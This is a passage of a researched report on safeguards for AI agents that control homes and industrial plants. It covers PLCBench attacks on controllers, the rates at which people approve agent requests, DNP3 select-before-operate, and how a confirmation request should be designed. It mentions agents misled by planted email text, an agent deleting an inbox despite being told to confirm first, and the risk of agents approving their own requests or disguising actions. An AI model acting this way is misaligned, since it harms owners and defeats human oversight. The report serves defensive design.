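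In the replica, any of the three supervisory computers can control both tanks, so the agent could be allowed to reset one without approval while operators use another. Before the agent restarts a tank's process, a separate program could be required to confirm from sensor readings that the process can stop safely. If no such program exists, a person could be required to approve the restart. Resetting everything should have the strictest conditions because it would remove the operators' screens and interrupt both tanks.

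Even resetting one computer could interrupt an urgent repair. Normal engineering work also generates traffic, and an agent that mistook the repair for an attack could change the engineer's login halfway through. The replica automatically sends new addresses to the machines that need them, but a real plant would also need a reliable way to get new credentials to its staff.

Pogorelec suggests a more modest use of the method, a screen that shows the probability that an intruder has reached each machine. This would not require reinforcement learning, and operators would still decide whether to restart anything.

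### Write access and physical effect

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave language-model agents network access to real PLCs that controlled simulated processes. The agents caused a lasting harmful change in the process in 75 of 240 attempts (31%). In another 62, they changed a value that affected the process without causing a lasting harmful change. Write access to a relevant value therefore led to the full effect in 55% of cases (75 of 137), which is far too often to treat such access as harmless. The most common barrier was getting a valid reading from the controller, and 98 attempts ended before the agent did so. An authorised agent already has a working connection, so its owner also needs to limit what it can write.

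Booz Allen, a consultancy, reported stronger results in October. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that AI models in the company's isolated laboratory met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. The models adapted when something blocked them. Booz Allen sells security assessments of industrial systems (*OT Cybersecurity for Business*) and benefits if customers worry about such attacks. But the result fits with the recorded attacks on real plants, and it supports placing limits where the agent cannot change them.

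### What test beds leave out

The Fraunhofer machine sorts three kinds of disc, and the KTH network has two tanks. A mistake in either affects very little else. In a large plant, one unit's output is often another unit's input, so an agent could improve its target reading while causing problems elsewhere in the plant. The number of possible states also grows quickly as a system gets larger. Le and Stadler estimated that they would need about 100 million observations to learn how traffic varied with the full state of even their small network, so they used a simpler model based on the attacker's actions.

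Test equipment usually responds as its designers expect. In the KTH model, every reset takes effect immediately and returns the process to normal. An old controller might take several minutes to restart, or not restart at all. Some controllers keep their programs in battery-backed memory, and switching one off when the battery is flat can erase its program. Sabin (2026) notes in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that industrial systems can also be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands. An agent that repeatedly queries such a controller might disrupt it without sending a write command.

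The Fraunhofer researchers could take their time over each deployment, but a technician under pressure to restart a stopped production line may be less careful. Sabin reports that many operators of critical services are short of staff and money, which leaves fewer people to check an agent's work. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that ADMITBench does not establish how alarm fatigue or excessive trust in automation would affect operators, and recommend studying these effects directly.

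The published descriptions of the disc sorter and the KTH replica do not include a separate safety instrumented system. Adding one could make an agent look safer, but it could also reveal new problems. The agent might trip the system so often that staff felt pressure to bypass it, or the agent might restart a process before anyone had found out why the system tripped.

Le and Stadler plan to try their agent on an industrial test bed with a partner and to add safety constraints. Running it for several weeks with no attack under way would be especially useful because every restart would be a false alarm. The plant's manager could then judge whether the protection was worth that many interruptions.

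## Evidence on human confirmation of physical actions

People approve nearly all requests from agents, and in one test with 1,053 people they approved most of the dangerous ones too. Confirmation is therefore a weak safeguard when people have to give it often. It makes more sense for the few actions with irreversible consequences, and only after fixed limits have blocked the worst requests. Most of the evidence comes from coding and personal data, so applying it to physical devices such as locks and valves takes some guesswork.

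### Undoing the command and undoing the harm

An undo button prevents harm only if somebody notices the mistake and presses it in time, for example to close a window before a burglar gets in.

Many actions are reversible up to a deadline. If an agent turns off the heating in January, the owner may have most of a day before a pipe freezes. If it unlocks the front door while a stranger is trying the handle, the owner has about a second. The right safeguard also depends on what waiting would cost, as in these examples from an ordinary house:

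| Action | Can people undo the consequences? | Time until harm | Cost of delay | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off a living-room lamp | Yes | Rarely any harm | Annoyance | Undo button |
| Lower the heating by 3 degrees | Yes, for some hours | Hours | Small | Undo button and a fixed minimum temperature |
| Close the garage door | No, if it hits somebody | Seconds | Small | Countdown with a warning sound, and an obstacle sensor |
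| Unlock the front door | No, if a stranger enters | Seconds | Somebody waits outside | Confirmation |
| Turn on the oven with nobody in the kitchen | No, if something catches fire | Minutes | A late dinner | Confirmation |
| Switch off the smoke alarms | No | Unknown until there is a fire | Small | Hard ban |
| Shut the water valve when a pipe bursts | Mostly | Waiting causes the harm | A flooded house | Immediate action, then a notice |

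These entries are judgements, and some would change with the circumstances. For example, shutting the water valve would be a bad default in a building where the same pipe feeds the sprinklers. A leak sensor wired to the valve could also shut it without a language model.

An agent that asks for confirmation does nothing if nobody answers, while an agent that starts a countdown acts unless someone cancels it. A countdown suits a garage door, where people nearby can hear the warning and step back, but not a front door when the owner is asleep.

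Software developers already take reversibility into account. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents at work and then surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 98.1% were more willing to let an agent read than to grant other requests, and 69.2% were less willing to let it delete files. One interviewee relied on backups to recover from mistakes. The researchers recommend that permission requests make clear whether the user can reverse the action. This matters even more for physical actions, such as unlocking a front door, because a backup can't undo them.

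### How often people say yes

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

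The testers worked in a test environment, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Anthropic also published the result while making an automated check the default, and a low score for people supported that decision. But neither fact easily explains the decline within sessions, because the same conditions applied throughout each session.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read approval requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using an agent.

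Many people eventually turn off approval requests. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic reasonably interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. Watching works less well for a lock because the bolt moves before anyone can interrupt.

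The wording of a request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. The way users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. Users had approved actions automatically in 80 of these cases, and in 31 the request displayed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. A short, routine-looking command can run a script that does almost anything, so reading the command carefully would not have helped much.

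### Asking in plain language

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who do not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, each described in plain language. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the participants had set, and seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

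| | Asked about every action | Model decides which actions to ask about | User sets standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests for approval per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | About 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The standing rules did badly partly because most of them left the decision for later. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. It is unclear why they were more lenient than the other groups. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that the dangerous cases were already covered.

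People blocked far more in Yan's study than in Anthropic's, but the two tests measured different things. Yan's participants read plain descriptions, and they had not requested more than a third of the actions. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single dangerous command among many routine ones. In a home, approval requests could be as clear as those in Yan's study, but bad ones would probably be as rare as in Anthropic's. Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake. In the group that decided on every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would appreciate.

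Reducing the number of confirmation requests did not make people stricter. The group with model-screened requests answered 10 instead of 18, but approved slightly more of the unrequested actions. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anybody, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from screening over months of use.

None of the study's 18 actions operated a device. Yan's full list of consequences includes controlling something in the physical world, but the study covered only spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

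### Deciding what data to share

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied the related question of whether software could learn a person's decisions and make them on that person's behalf. They asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant. Each participant made 20 decisions about sharing data with tools for travel, banking, health and other purposes. The options were to always share, share this time, refuse this time or always refuse. In five of the 20 decisions, the assistant also requested data that the task did not need.

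Almost all participants (97%) shared unnecessary data at least once, and none made the right choice for every item. They shared unnecessary data 78% of the time when they mistakenly thought it was necessary, and more than a third of the time when they correctly identified it as unnecessary. A person asked to confirm an action can therefore fail to recognise a bad request, or recognise it and approve it anyway.

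The researchers' program predicted people's decisions with 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% when it made only its most confident predictions. It could spare people many requests to approve calendar and music actions. It would be a poor basis for deciding whether to unlock doors because, as with the smartphone permissions that Groschupp and colleagues studied, it would copy people's tendency to approve too much.

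The study is about access to data. Its tools include lighting control, but participants decided whether to share information with that tool, not whether it could switch the lights on. Wu and colleagues say that actions in the real world need separate treatment. Sharing data is a useful comparison in one respect, since nobody can take back a passport number after sharing it. But the harm from sharing it usually depends on what somebody later does with the number, while a closing garage door can hurt a person immediately.

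### Control rooms and alarms

Industrial operators were overloaded with alarms long before AI agents. In July 1994, before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to the UK's Health and Safety Executive. Their screens also showed an outlet valve as open when it was shut, which would have misled even a calm operator.

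Engineers reduce the number of alarms and rank the rest. EEPower's *Substation Commissioning and Testing* recommends setting priorities under ANSI/ISA-18.2, an alarm management standard, and using deadbands. A deadband is a margin that keeps a reading hovering around a limit from repeatedly setting off the same alarm. An agent's requests need similar treatment. If an agent asks to open a valve, gets no answer and asks again every minute, the operator should see one request with a count beside it.

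Operators can also rely too much on automation that is usually right. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, volunteers flying a simulated aircraft had a reliable but imperfect automated aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and sometimes followed its wrong advice even though accurate instruments contradicted it. A well-behaved agent could have the same effect on the person confirming its requests, because a long run of sensible requests gives that person good reason to trust the agent and makes the next request harder to question.

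### Select before operate

Power companies have their own way of checking physical commands twice. Many of them, along with water companies, use DNP3, a set of rules for messages between a control centre and the computers at remote sites. A control centre can open a circuit breaker with a single message or with two, according to the DNP Users Group's *A DNP3 Protocol Primer* (2005). The version with two messages is called select before operate:

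1. The control centre sends a "select" message that names the breaker and the action.
2. The computer at the substation prepares that breaker, starts a timer and replies.
3. The control centre checks the reply and sends an "operate" message.
4. The substation computer acts only if the second message matches the first and arrives before the timer runs out.

Requiring a selection message before the "operate" message catches several communication errors. Inductive Automation's *system.dnp3* lists separate error codes for an "operate" message that arrives too late, one with no matching selection, and one with the wrong format. If interference changed breaker 12 to breaker 13 in the "operate" message, it would no longer match the selection and nothing would move. Software Toolbox, which sells industrial communication software, describes a setting that reads the outputs back after a command.

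The method does not catch a wrong choice. Suppose an operator means to open breaker 12 but clicks on 13. Both messages name breaker 13, so they match, and the wrong street loses power. A person does not necessarily check the command again before the second message is sent. According to Schneider Electric's *Configure the DNP3-Specific Control Properties on DNP3 Output Points*, the company's ClearSCADA control software sends the second message automatically after a valid reply to the first.

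A malicious authorised sender can send both messages. MITRE, which catalogues attack methods, describes malware for electricity grids that can do this. *Securing Substations through Command* points out that the commands to open breakers in the Ukrainian blackout of 2015 came from a computer in the control centre, so their origin gave the substations no sign that they were illegitimate.

*DNP3 Secure Authentication v5* (2011), an extension of the protocol, verifies the sender more strictly. The substation computer answers every control command with a challenge, and the sender has to reply using a secret key. This can identify the individual user, whereas the BACnet certificates used in buildings identify only a device. An owner could therefore give an agent its own user number and a narrow role. The standard addresses impersonation, altered messages and resent old messages, but like other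 authentication it cannot stop a misled agent that has the right key.

People who switch power equipment are also taught to check their own actions. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, lists self-verification among the most important ways to avoid switching errors, along with audits and a healthy safety culture. This experience with physical actions is relevant, but it concerns trained staff checking their own work, whereas a resident who receives an agent's request on a phone has less training and did not plan the action.

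An owner could combine the two ideas by having the agent select the breaker or lock and a person send the command to operate it. A program would check that the command matches the selection. This adds a second decision, which ordinary select-before-operate does not require.

### Two hundred requests or four

Suppose an agent in a large house carries out 200 actions a day, and 2% of them are irreversible. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each decision when the agent asked about everything. At that speed, confirming all 200 actions would take about 27 minutes a day, while confirming only the four irreversible ones would take about half a minute.

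The 2% figure is an assumption. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by agents were irreversible, but Claude classified the calls, and almost half were for software engineering. The share could be much higher for an agent that controls a house with motorised doors.

Most of the benefit depends on how often the person notices and refuses a bad request, and a smaller part comes from saving time. Four irreversible actions a day make 1,460 a year. If one in 100 requests is bad, the person receives about 15 bad requests a year. The last column of this table shows the results with fixed limits that block 80% of bad requests before anyone sees them.

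| Share of bad requests refused | Where the share comes from | Bad actions a year with confirmation only | Bad actions a year with fixed limits as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more requests | 13.9 | 2.8 |
| 17% | Anthropic's testers early in a session | 12.1 | 2.4 |
| 60% | Yan's participants, asked about every action | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| 90% | Hypothetical, a very attentive person | 1.5 | 0.3 |

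If cutting the requests from 200 to four raises the share of bad requests that people refuse from 5% to 17%, it prevents about two bad actions a year. The fixed limits then prevent almost ten more. Confirmation works much better if people refuse 60% of bad requests, but that rate is not a safe assumption when nearly all requests are fine.

The last column may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that people refuse the same share of bad requests after the limits have blocked some of them, and the remaining ones may be harder to recognise. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of them, or about 5%.

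Somebody also has to decide which actions are irreversible. Yan used a language model to sort tools by their consequences. When Yan used the model's labels to simulate a ban on each kind of action, 14% of the tools that the ban should have stopped got through. For five of ten difficult tools, the action-type label changed between runs. A home has few enough devices that the owner or manufacturer can write a fixed list instead, and any action missing from the list should require confirmation.

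### What a confirmation should contain

A request that reads "Allow the assistant to use Home Control?" gives a person almost nothing to judge. A useful one shows the device, the effect, the origin of the request and the current state:

| Information | Example for a front door | Mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Front door, holiday cottage | The agent chose the wrong lock or the wrong house |
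| Effect | Unlocks the door until somebody locks it again | The owner expected it to lock again after ten seconds |
| Origin | The agent sent this after reading an email from outside your contacts | The command came from planted text |
| Current state | Locked, vacation mode on, nobody detected since Sunday | The command is normal but the timing is wrong |

The origin is the hardest of these to provide, because the hub needs a record like FORGE's, but it is the most useful against attacks like the calendar invitation. The request should name the email's sender without quoting the email, since an attacker could write "already approved by the landlord" in the subject line.

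A fixed program should fill in the approval request from the command itself and from trusted records. If the agent writes the description, a misled agent can describe unlocking the door as "checking the lock". The program should also limit the approval to that exact command and to a minute or so, as select-before-operate does. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had approved an action, and the agent then did something different from what the developer expected.

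The confirmation request has to reach the person through a channel the agent cannot write to. An agent that can operate the owner's phone could press "approve" itself, and one that controls the chat window could change what the owner reads there. A keypad by the door would work, as would a fingerprint-protected phone app that the agent cannot open. Telling the model to ask first does not replace such a channel. Yan mentions a safety researcher who instructed an agent to confirm before acting, and it began deleting email from the researcher's inbox anyway.

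The current state shown to the operator also needs protection. Security assessors have shown that they could manipulate industrial devices while sending false readings to the operator's screen, according to *Corporate LAN Documentation*, a page from the US government's computer emergency team. Confirmation for a dangerous valve should therefore include a reading from a sensor on a separate connection, or require someone to check the valve in person.

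Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. If an owner refuses to unlock the front door, the agent should not try the garage next. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the person may just be tired. An "always allow" button is convenient for lamps, but requests to unlock the front door should not include one.

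### Habit and delay

One objection to human confirmation is that people approve requests by habit and, when they don't, answer too slowly. The figures support the claim about habit, and Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that making people click "OK" every few steps does not lead to safe behaviour. Slow answers are a problem whenever the owner is asleep or the process is fast. These problems also limit what can be expected of the confirmations Google added for controlling devices.

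The best approach is to ask for confirmation rarely and never let safety depend on the answer alone. Some evidence suggests that people engage more with bigger questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though they may reject many plans because they want different work done, not because they see a danger. Still, a plan such as "heat the house to 20 degrees every weekday morning until March" gives an owner more to think about than another request to change a thermostat. It also covers many later actions, as does the final confirmation in the Fraunhofer assistant for programming controllers, so the fixed temperature limits still have to apply each morning.

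Giving people more authority over an agent doesn't always improve results. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang et al., 2026) varied how much a person could intervene in tasks such as rebooking a flight. Treating the person as an equal partner let agents complete up to 65.4% of the tasks they had failed on their own. Giving the person still more authority brought smaller gains and sometimes made the results worse. These tasks were not physical, but an owner who wants to approve every action for safety would probably see something similar.

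The owner has to choose in advance what happens when nobody responds in time. In a home, the front door stays locked, the heating stays at a safe minimum, and an alarm goes off for a possible fall. The missed fall in the home-video test supports sounding the alarm. In a plant, the process should keep its last approved target while that remains safe, and otherwise the safety system should stop it.

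A plant's managers could also test their own operators' attention. Every few weeks, they could send a request that should be refused, make sure that approving it has no effect on the equipment, and record what the operator does. If operators approve most of these requests, the managers should stop the agent from taking that action or limit it more strictly, because another confirmation screen is unlikely to help.
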